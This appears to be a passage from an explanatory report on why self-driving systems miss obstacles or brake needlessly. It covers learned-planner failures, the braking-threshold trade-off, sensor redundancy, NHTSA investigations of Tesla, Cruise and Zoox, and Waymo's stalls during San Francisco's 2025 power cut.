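*MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing modular stacks in a simulator, illustrates the left-hand column. It measures perception error by comparing the objects the stack detects with those in the simulator, whose true positions are known. It then measures prediction error with an allowance for perception error, so that a misplaced car isn't counted as a prediction failure. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review without measurements of its own, Kapse (2026) agrees that errors are easier to trace in modular designs but notes that they also spread between modules. For example,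 a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path even if the planner works perfectly.

End-to-end training reduces the compounding of errors and the loss of information between modules, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026). The survey also describes early end-to-end systems as more sensitive to conditions that differ from their training data.

Neural-network driving systems have also detected road users and still planned paths that did not account for them. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes one scene with an ordinary missed detection, in which UniAD fails to detect a bus directly in front of the car, and another in which it detects a road user approaching from the side but still plans to drive straight on. *Challenger* (2025) describes cases similar to the second for UniAD and SparseDrive, in which the forecast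 of the other vehicle's motion was reasonably accurate but the chosen path did not account for it. This can happen because the learned planner draws on the network's internal features as well as the list of detected objects, so a pedestrian can be on the list and have almost no influence on the path.

Two papers from late 2026 measured how often the planner causes collisions. Seyam and colleagues examined DiffusionDrive's collisions in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulation of near-crash situations, and found that the model had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 percent of them. Their criterion was generous, because it required finding the vehicle only about half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so a detection that flickered or came late could pass. Their retraining provides stronger evidence. When they changed only the planner and left perception as it was, DiffusionDrive's collision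 rate fell from 37.5 to 19.2 percent, so perception must already have contained enough information to avoid many of those crashes.

In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested 16 hand-written planners in place of UniAD's learned one, using the same perception. Across 436 simulated scenarios, nine of the hand-written planners drove better than the learned planner and seven drove worse. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It did particularly well with stationary cars, which it hit in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for the learned planner. In one of these scenarios, UniAD detects a stationary car 20 metres ahead. The learned planner drives into it four seconds later, while the hand-written one steers around it.

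UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of them the best hand-written planner completed the route. Look attributes those 31 crashes to the learned planner. The other 151 could be due to missed detections, weaknesses that both planners share, or attacking cars that made a collision unavoidable. So the planner's share of UniAD's crashes is at least 17 percent, while the 95.9 percent for DiffusionDrive is probably close to a maximum. Both simulations are deliberately harsh, and neither model is a commercial system.

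Open-loop testing, which is widely used, can hide these failures. It compares the planned path with the one a human driver took, but the plan never moves the car. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites an earlier finding that removing the perception input barely changes the scores, because the car's own motion largely determines them. A planner can therefore score well without using any information about other traffic.

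### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The most important official case about learned perception in consumer cars concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human has to supervise. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. Bright sun, fog and airborne dust can leave a camera with little usable information, so Tesla added software to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

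NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By the time it closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

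In those cases, the software silently failed to detect both the vehicle and its own inability to detect one. The driver, the only backup, got little or no warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises experiments showing that when automation fails without a signal, people brake later than when driving themselves, and that those busy with another task react more slowly to a lane-keeping failure.

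The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It probably would not have changed the other six. NHTSA did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla announced a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare.

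On the day it closed the first stage of its investigation, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. In the document that opened the analysis, NHTSA raises concerns about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and lists six more incidents for review.

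Nine crashes in 3.2 million cars is not a crash rate. The 3.2 million figure counts every car with the software, however rarely its owner uses it, and doesn't measure how many miles those cars drove in fog. The count of nine may be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. It asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help calculate the missing rate. It also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. Other requests asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate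 in all conditions" were accurate.

NHTSA requested the size of the training datasets for two versions of the visibility check, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the counts of correct and false alarms. The check therefore appears to be a trained classifier itself. If so, it can miss unfamiliar kinds of glare, just as a detector can miss an unfamiliar kind of truck.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. By mid-November 2026, no recall or decision to close the case had become public, so the investigation appears to still be open.

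### Cummings's argument and the evidence against it

Cummings's essay makes the broadest case against relying on such systems without more oversight, though she does not want a ban. She argues that a driving network makes statistical guesses from its training examples and lacks judgement when information is missing, and that its possible failures are extremely hard to predict because there are too many to model. In her view, automation shifts human error from drivers to developers rather than removing it, and a developer's error can have no effect until a particular situation triggers it.

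No prominent reply addresses Cummings by name, but several findings count against parts of her argument. The predictable systems could recognise little. For example, the camera in the 2015 Tesla had learned to recognise the backs of vehicles, and it failed to recognise the side of a trailer. In tests by Seyam and colleagues, DiffusionDrive detected the dangerous vehicle in 93 percent of runs and was most reliable at detecting vehicles approaching from the side, but it still crashed in half of those side-on runs. Cummings presents phantom braking as an unanticipated failure, but the 2009 Cadillac manual had already warned of braking for signs and guardrails.

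Some of her examples also involve vehicles that the self-driving car had detected. In June 2022 a Cruise car turning left stopped in the middle of a junction because its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car drove straight on and hit it. The software had detected that car, just as the lidar had detected the articulated bus in the following year's crash. Knowing that detection worked helps an engineer decide what to repair, but it does not weaken her point about unpredictability, since Cruise foresaw neither crash.

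Engineers may be unable to predict a network's failures by reasoning about it, but they can search for them systematically. The automated search by Seyam and colleagues took about 30 hours of computing on a graphics processor to find 50 failures for each model. Such a search finds only what its designers specify, in this case a single vehicle on a collision course.

*Assessing Dependability of Emergent Large-Scale Autonomous Systems in the Wild* (Jha, 2021) objects to judging a whole vehicle by its neural network. In Jha's experiments, random hardware faults had almost no effect on safety because the rest of the system compensated for them. That result is reassuring about brief errors, but less so about 12 frames of glare, where the same error recurs in each frame and tracking has nothing to correct it with.

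Some apparent network failures have other causes. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists sensor placement that leaves a blind region, poor synchronisation between components, and overloaded processors. If a processor delivers a correct detection half a second late, a car at 40 km/h has already travelled more than 5 metres, and retraining the network would not remove the delay.

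## Why can a car not avoid both missed obstacles and needless braking?

A car's software can only estimate the probability that an obstacle is real and in the way, so engineers have to choose how high that probability must be before the car brakes. If they set this threshold low, the car brakes for shadows, but if they set it high, the car brakes too late for some real obstacles or not at all.

### A rule for when to brake

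Let p be the probability that the car will hit something unless it brakes. Let Cc be the cost of that collision and Cb the cost of braking hard for nothing, measured in the same unit. If the car drives on, its expected cost is p × Cc. If it brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cb, because the braking is wasted only when there was nothing to hit. The car should therefore brake when

p × Cc > (1 − p) × Cb.

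Collecting the terms with p on the left gives p × (Cb + Cc) > Cb, so the threshold is

p = Cb / (Cb + Cc).

Suppose engineers rate a collision as 999 times as bad as a needless hard stop. The car should then brake whenever the chance of a collision without braking exceeds 1 in 1,000. Nearly all hard stops close to that threshold will be needless, even though the car is following the rule correctly.

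The threshold also depends on traffic. If a truck is following closely, a needless stop might be ten times as harmful as on an empty road, which raises the threshold to about 1 percent. The rule also assumes that braking prevents the whole collision. If braking would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, measured this trade-off with an emergency brake they built for a golf cart. When radar finds a possible obstacle, the software checks the matching patch of the camera image for edges, which are abrupt changes in brightness. It confirms the obstacle if at least 2.5 percent of the patch's pixels lie on an edge.

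One of the researchers labelled 317 such patches by hand, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. With the threshold at 2.5 percent, the software missed one obstacle and wrongly confirmed 80 empty patches. At 8 percent, it missed 29 obstacles and wrongly confirmed 24 empty patches. The higher threshold adds 28 misses and removes 56 false confirmations, which is worthwhile on this sample only if a miss is less than twice as bad as a false confirmation.

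But obstacles are much rarer on a normal drive than in this sample. If the radar flagged 1,000 harmless spots for every real obstacle, the same increase in the threshold would remove about 2,000 false confirmations for each additional miss. The researchers kept the lower threshold. Their cart braked in all 33 staged sessions with a real threat, and also in all three sessions where objects stood beside its path.

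### Why rare hazards lead to so many false alarms

Suppose a detector checks ten frames a second and raises a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000. In an hour, it checks 36,000 frames and raises 3.6 false alarms.

If a real emergency occurs once every 1,000 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each real one, even if the detector never misses anything. The chance that a given alarm is real is about 0.03 percent, which is below the 0.1 percent threshold in the example above, so the car should not brake hard on a single alarm from this detector. To have only one false alarm per real emergency, the detector could raise a false alarm in only one frame out of 36 million.

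### Waiting for more frames

The usual fix is to brake only if the obstacle appears in several consecutive frames. This helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, because errors tend to persist from frame to frame. At the error rate above, independent false alarms would occur three times in a row about once in 28 million hours. But if a shadow that causes one false alarm has a 90 percent chance of causing another in each following frame, requiring three frames only reduces the false alarms from 3.6 to 2.9 an hour.

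A car that waits for more evidence before braking has less distance in which to stop. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), a car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. Suppose an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead and the car waits 0.6 seconds before braking. It covers 12 metres in that time, which leaves 13 metres for braking, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 13) = 13.9 metres a second, or about 50 km/h.

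For an obstacle right at the stopping distance, the calculation simplifies to

impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × initial speed × delay).

Impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, so the first moments of delay add the most speed. A delay of 0.1 seconds leads to an impact at 20 km/h. The three-frame rule delays braking by 0.2 seconds, the time between the first frame and the third, and leads to an impact at 29 km/h. A one-second hold like the one in Uber's test car would lead to an impact at 64 km/h. A car with room to spare can still stop in time despite these delays.

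The wait can also last longer than planned, because one missed frame restarts the count. If a detector finds a real pedestrian in 90 percent of frames and its errors are independent, it has only a 73 percent chance of finding her in all of the first three.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated how missing and false objects affect two rule-based controllers: an adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake that acted when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away. There were no collisions in 720 runs with normal perception.

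The researchers then briefly hid the vehicle ahead from the software. In highway traffic, when it was hidden for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average and the car crashed in 27.3 percent of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and estimated the danger from scratch.

False obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of the highway runs. Most of these obstacles lasted less than 0.3 seconds, and requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before braking reduced false emergency braking by 63.7 percent. The paper does not report how much this rule delayed braking for real obstacles.

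These percentages are not crash rates for real traffic, because the researchers chose how long the errors lasted and how often they occurred. They also modelled deliberate interference, which can be more persistent than ordinary error, and intentionally used simple controllers.

### Which errors matter

Most perception errors would hardly change how a car drives. A standard accuracy test penalises a detector as much for missing a parked car 50 metres away in another lane as for missing a stopped car straight ahead. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) instead rates each error by the braking or steering it would require.

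The measure for a missed object is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. The measure for a false object is the speed the car would lose by braking needlessly for it. It equals the braking needed to avoid the object, averaged over the frames in which braking was needed, multiplied by how long the object lasted. A third measure is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object.

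In one example, a false object stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. The braking required was gentle, at most 1.6 metres per second squared, but it added up to a speed loss of 7.2 metres per second (26 km/h). A rule that waits for three frames would not filter out an object that lasts this long.

The researchers applied the measures to three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, a second public collection of recorded driving. Between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the level they defined as critical. Counting errors ranked the systems differently from measuring the errors' effects. On nuScenes, the CenterPoint system produced more false cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 compared with 36,239), but the total speed lost to false cars would have been about 50 percent greater with AB3DMOT because its false cars required more braking on average.

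Many of the errors rated critical are harmless. The filter for possible collisions doesn't account for lanes, so it includes oncoming cars on the other side of the road. About 90 percent of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the car's path. The measures also count a real car as missed if the detector places it more than 2 metres from its true position, although a planner might be able to handle that error. The measures are useful for finding errors worth examining, but they don't measure how many would end in a crash.

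Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) try to calculate accident probabilities directly in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. In their model, a car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and facing a hazard that requires braking or not. They took the rates of moving between states from recordings of human drivers. In five sets of experiments, they calculated the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving.

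When the planner was perfect and perception initially missed one hazard in 1,000, the chance of a serious accident was 0.1 percent and the chance of a minor one was 0.12 percent. When perception was perfect and the planner failed at a rate of 1 in 100,000, apparently per hour spent facing hazards, those chances were 1.2 percent and about 2 percent. If both could fail, the result depended almost entirely on how often the planner failed on hazards detected in time.

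This ranking depends heavily on assumptions. The researchers had no data on how often the planner fails, so they tried a range of values. They also assumed that the car always detects an overlooked hazard after a short delay, and their results imply that it then almost always avoids an accident. Even at ten hazards an hour, which is probably too few given the rates in the data, the car would overlook about 90 hazards in 9,100 hours. A total accident risk of 0.22 percent over that time means that roughly one in 40,000 overlooked hazards leads to an accident. If late detection is more dangerous than that, perception matters much more.

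The model also doesn't count needless braking as an accident, so Cb in the braking rule is zero, and so is the threshold. In this model, a car that braked for every shadow would have the same accident risk as one that never braked for shadows. The model can help a company decide whether to improve perception or planning, but not where to set the threshold.

### Sharper perception

To reduce both missed obstacles and needless braking, a car needs better information, so that it assigns probabilities closer to one for real obstacles and closer to zero for false ones. A more accurate detector seems the obvious way to get that information.

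Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested whether giving a detector sharper images improves braking. They ran the same detector on camera images at 320 and 640 pixels and passed each set of detected objects to the same braking controller. They compared the controller's commands with those the true scene required, penalising both weak and needless braking.

Across 34,149 frames from nuScenes, using the sharper image changed the penalty in 2,893 and raised it in 46.9 percent of those. Always using the sharper image reduced the total penalty by 1.1 percent, but the uncertainty range ran from an 18.3 percent increase to a 17.4 percent reduction.

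To find out why, the researchers analyzed a smaller set of 3,376 frames, giving the controller the true positions of correctly detected objects to exclude errors in estimating distance. With sharper images, the detector reported more objects, both real and false. In 76 percent of the frames that got worse, the sharper image had added a false object that the controller reacted to. In 62 percent of the frames that improved, it had recovered a missed object that the car needed to brake for.

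Sharper perception can still help substantially. On KITTI, an older collection of recorded driving, the same change reduced the braking penalty by 52 percent. The study evaluates each frame separately and estimates positions from a single camera, so the harm may be smaller in a car that also has lidar and tracks objects over time.

### Mixed sensors

Adding a second sensor does not reduce both kinds of error if the software combines the two sensors with a simple rule. Suppose each sensor misses a dangerous obstacle in one case out of 1,000, reports a false one equally often, and makes its errors independently of the other.

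| Braking rule | Missed obstacles | False obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 1,000,000 |

Tesla's 2015 cars needed both radar and camera to detect a target. With three sensors and a majority vote, missed obstacles and needless braking both become much rarer. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes this argument for three sensing systems whose dangerous errors are nearly independent. The paper notes that cameras and lidar tend to fail differently, even in the same bad weather. A camera may miss an object, while lidar may report a false one because particles in the air reflect its pulses.

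*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies majority voting to a whole car. A main driving channel uses all sensors together and also handles comfort. Each sensor channel calculates its own safety limits, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates the limits from two or more channels. A single sensor that reports a false obstacle therefore cannot trigger an emergency stop.

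The improvement is much smaller if the sensors' errors coincide. If one in ten of each sensor's misses has a cause that affects all three, the majority vote misses about 100 obstacles in a million instead of 3. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) points out that the errors of redundant neural networks are not necessarily independent. Networks trained on similar recordings may all lack examples of the same unusual vehicle, even if one uses camera images and another lidar.

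Kaul and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell a real improvement from a change of threshold. They compared BEVFusion, which combines lidar and camera, with two systems that use lidar alone. On nuScenes, BEVFusion produced 454 critical false cars, against 3,468 and 4,816 for the lidar systems, but it also had 919 critical missed cars, against 764 and 696. On Argoverse 2, it again had the fewest critical false cars, and its critical misses fell between those of the other two.

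All three systems used a confidence threshold of 0.1, but the same score can mean different things in different networks. That threshold may simply be stricter for BEVFusion than for the other two. Testing this would require adjusting the thresholds until all three systems missed the same number of cars, then comparing their false detections.

### Obstacles of any class

The lidar algorithm that Bansal and colleagues tested can detect objects without classifying them, so it misses fewer unfamiliar objects, such as a mattress or a fallen tree, that are not on a detector's fixed list of classes. But it can add false detections, because spray and dust also reflect laser light and the algorithm is not trained to recognize them.

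Engineers then need other rules to decide what counts as an obstacle. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar system that ignores objects below a minimum size, with a larger minimum for objects that do not touch the ground. Such a rule can filter out a drifting leaf, but it might also filter out the end of a thin pole sticking out of a truck.

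The golf cart's edge test also avoids classification, but it has trouble with smooth or dark surfaces. A corrugated metal sheet 10.7 metres away and a building front in near-darkness both had too few edges to pass. The test also produced more false confirmations after dark, when street lights and reflections added edges. In the evening, 27 percent of confirmations were correct, compared with 77 percent in controlled daytime driving.

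### A separate emergency brake

An independent emergency brake can stop the car when the main software fails to, whether perception missed the obstacle or the planner ignored it. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) adds one to a neural network that plans a path from camera images. A separate detector looks for objects in the front-camera image, and a rule slows the car if avoiding one would require braking harder than 3 metres per second squared.

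In 150 simulated scenes based on recorded drives, each run twice with the brake and twice without, the brake reduced the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11. But the average number in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 24. The brake removed about 2.5 at-fault collisions for each rear-end collision it added. It also caused at-fault collisions in three scenes that the car had completed with a full score without the brake.

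The researchers faced the same trade-off when tuning the brake. An early version, tested on recordings of earlier runs, reacted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. But it also braked in 29 of 46 incident-free runs, mainly because parked cars at the kerb seemed to extend into the lane. The researchers then narrowed the strip of road that the brake monitored and made other changes. The final version reacted that early in only 29 of the 41 collisions and braked needlessly in 19 of 62 incident-free runs. In one set of runs with this version, 12 at-fault collisions remained, and half of them involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side that entered the narrower strip too late or never.

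The results probably overstate how well the brake works, because the researchers tuned it on the same 150 scenes they used to test it. The simulator's scoring also favours caution, since being hit from behind does not count as a failure. The detector recognises only people and six kinds of vehicle, so the brake would not react to a deer or a fallen ladder.

Pan and colleagues' system is more independent. It has its own lidar low on the front of the car, its own small computer and direct control of the brakes. It receives the planned path from the main software and calculates the strip of road that the car's body will cover, including the extra width in a turn. It checks whether any solid object in that strip requires an emergency stop.

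The shape of this strip affects whether the car stops in time. In simulations, a car drove at up to 30 km/h towards a cylinder at the strip's outer edge, on straight roads and in curves. With a simpler four-sided area, the system detected the cylinder in every trial, but too late to stop in 36.1 percent of them. With a strip based only on the car's rear corners, it missed the cylinder in 57.7 percent of trials. With the full strip, the car stopped in time in every trial. Every trial contained a real obstacle, so the results do not show how often each shape would cause needless braking.

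A separate test of the braking decision used 200,000 simulated encounters with a vehicle braking ahead and 200,000 with a pedestrian-sized target crossing the car's path. It excluded collisions that even an immediate reaction could not have prevented.

| Encounter | Avoidable collisions with no brake command | Brake commands when no collision was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 75 of 140,292 (0.05 percent) | 4 of 18 (22 percent) |
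| Target crosses | 8,387 of 34,663 (24.2 percent) | 799 of 71,497 (1.1 percent) |

The 22 percent figure is weak evidence because only 18 encounters with a braking vehicle would have ended harmlessly. The crossing results are more informative. The system waits for two or three consecutive lidar scans before most brake commands, which keeps false interventions rare but contributes to missing almost a quarter of the avoidable collisions. Pan and colleagues accept this tradeoff because they expect the main software to deal with anyone who is visible for longer, but if the main software also misses the pedestrian, nothing else will stop the car.

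The miss rate may also understate the danger, because the study counts brake commands, not collisions avoided. In crossing encounters, the command came on average 0.35 seconds before the impact would have happened, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to start responding. The false intervention rate leaves out stops that spray or dust might cause, because the simulation made measurements of real objects less precise but never added false objects. The simulation also covered only one object at a time and speeds of 3 to 30 km/h.

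A separate brake is also not completely independent if it relies on the main software's planned path. If that path is wrong, the brake may monitor the wrong strip of road.

### Slowing down when perception is uncertain

A car can slow down a little instead of braking fully or driving on. Slowing a little needlessly does much less harm than a needless emergency stop, so the braking rule justifies it at a much lower probability of danger.

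In the earlier example, the car was travelling at 72 km/h when the obstacle appeared 25 metres ahead. If the car has already slowed to 54 km/h, it covers 9 metres during the same 0.6-second delay and needs another 14 to brake, stopping 2 metres short of the obstacle. Ganiuly and colleagues tested this kind of response by slowing the simulated car whenever its perception became unstable. Collisions after the vehicle ahead disappeared fell from 27.3 to 9.4 percent of highway runs, while average travel time rose by 6.8 percent.

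It is hard for a car to know when to slow down. Tesla's check for poor camera visibility and the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built are both attempts to solve this problem. If engineers tuned that monitor to catch nearly all missed detections, a car that relied on it would have fewer collisions caused by them, but false alarms would make it crawl through traffic that it perceived correctly.

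Cong and Luong tried using uncertainty more selectively, to choose the frames where the car should spend extra computing time on a sharper image. The detector's own uncertainty was no better than random choice at picking frames where this would improve the decision. Networks trained for the task did better for braking, but they achieved less than half of the possible improvement over random choice. Most lost their advantage once the researchers counted the networks' own running time.

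## Is stopping safe?

When driving software has low confidence about what lies ahead, it usually slows or stops the car. This rarely hurts anyone, and when it does, the injured person is usually following closely, often on a bicycle or motorcycle. Cars that stay stopped have mostly caused harm by blocking other people, including ambulance crews and firefighters.

### Phantom braking in Teslas

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars because drivers were reporting sudden braking on open highways. It closed the case on 29 June 2026. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency had received 1,182 complaints about a population of 695,000 cars, and Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own. Neither set included a crash or an injury.

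In a typical complaint, a car travelling at highway speed slowed by 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Each time, the driver was using adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. The drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

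NHTSA noticed that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. A plausible explanation is that the car no longer needed a matching radar reading before braking for a shadow. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity probably explains part of the decline, since complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage.

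NHTSA cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" when it closed the case, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. With almost 26,000 reports and no known crash, a single event of this kind must be unlikely to cause a crash while a driver is paying attention. Some crashes could still have gone uncounted, because a driver who ran into the back of a braking Tesla would have had no reason to suspect its software.

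### Cruise and Zoox

The record is worse for robotaxis in cities. NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in December 2022. The agency already knew of two people injured in crashes that involved hard braking, including a cyclist who was seriously hurt, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM's Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues*.

The closing report, NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), counts 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes to which Cruise cars contributed. Four of the crashes caused injuries, and all four involved a vulnerable road user (someone not enclosed in a vehicle, such as a cyclist). The hard-braking count includes every stop that exceeded limits such as a set rate of deceleration, whether or not the car had a good reason to brake, so it is impossible to calculate from these figures how often a needless stop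 leads to a crash.

Cruise recalled the software in August 2024 and gave three causes of the braking. The software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, the car's sensors could measure less precisely because that person was so near, or the software could react wrongly to a supposed danger ahead. In the first two cases, the person behind the car triggers the braking and is the most likely to be hit.

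Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, described two similar crashes to NHTSA. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated behind a Zoox test car, apparently to overtake it. The car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and the motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test car and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car.

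Both test cars had a safety driver. A driver can cut short a gradual slowdown by pressing the accelerator, as the Tesla owners did, but has almost no chance of undoing an emergency stop when a motorcycle is a few metres behind.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions to hard braking by Zoox cars. Zoox had argued that neither of the two braking problems behind them was a safety defect, because the crashes were mild and the situations rare. It still filed a recall in March 2025, citing NHTSA's position, after it had already updated all the cars.

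| | Tesla | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Feb 2022 to June 2026 | Dec 2022 to Aug 2024 | May 2024 to March 2025 |
| Vehicles covered | 695,000 | 1,194 | 258 |
| Crashes | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| People injured | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Outcome | Closed without a recall | Recall | Recall |

All seven injuries happened in crashes that involved vulnerable road users. The rows are not directly comparable, because Cruise and Zoox gave NHTSA records of hard stops from their own fleets, while much of the Tesla evidence came from drivers who chose to complain. But reporting alone is unlikely to explain the difference between no crashes among 695,000 Teslas and 14 among fewer than 1,500 robotaxis. The Teslas lost part of their speed on highways, where drivers tend to leave more room, whereas the robotaxis braked hard in city traffic.

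### Speed lost and distance behind

Suppose a car brakes, and the driver behind brakes just as hard after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The gap between them shrinks by

speed lost × reaction time.

When a Tesla slows by 24 km/h, or 6.7 metres a second, the gap to the car behind shrinks by 10 metres. At 108 km/h, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 60 metres, so 50 metres remain. A driver following only 10 metres behind would touch the Tesla's bumper.

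If a car brakes to a full stop from 40 km/h, a driver following at the same speed needs a gap of 17 metres to react and stop in time, assuming both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared. In dense city traffic the gap might be only 10 metres. The second driver would then have about one metre left for braking after reacting, and would hit the stationary car at 37 km/h. That crash would probably dent both cars and hurt nobody seriously, but it could badly injure a motorcyclist.

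A full stop on a freeway is even worse. When a car brakes to a stop from 108 km/h, the gap to the car behind shrinks by 45 metres. A driver two seconds behind can stop in time, but a driver one second behind hits the braking car with a speed difference of 43 km/h.

The formula assumes a steady gap and an alert follower. The motorcyclist in Las Vegas was accelerating, and the one in San Francisco was moving sideways across the lane, so both had less room than the formula suggests. Emergency braking is equally dangerous to the person behind whether or not the obstacle is real, but phantom braking is worse because it creates that danger without protecting anyone.

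### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across much of the city went dark. Waymo's cars recognised most of the dark signals, but many of the cars still ended up stopped in the road.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits at the intersection for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in the state, that the answer usually comes promptly.

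Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm it began returning cars to its depots because some of its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and the assistants fell behind. Cars waited at intersections, and the already chaotic traffic backed up behind them. At about 5:55 pm Waymo stopped offering rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Mayor Daniel Lurie had phoned the company's chief executive to ask for this after hearing that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

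Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, an average of about two per car, and after more than 96 percent of these stops the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases someone had to come and move the car, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this confuses the number of stops with the number of cars.

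Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The count of long stops also includes cars held up in ordinary traffic jams. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have passed more than four dark signals per stop.

Outside experts initially disagreed about the cause. Some quoted by Axios suspected that the power cut had interrupted the mobile network, so cars could not reach the assistants. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests, supports Koopman's view, but only Waymo has the records that could confirm that explanation.

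### Why a fallback that works for one car fails for hundreds

If one car stops at a confusing intersection on an ordinary day, a remote assistant answers quickly and other drivers go around the car. This works because the cars in a fleet normally need help at different times. A power cut makes them need help at once, so it is a common-cause failure even if every car works as designed.

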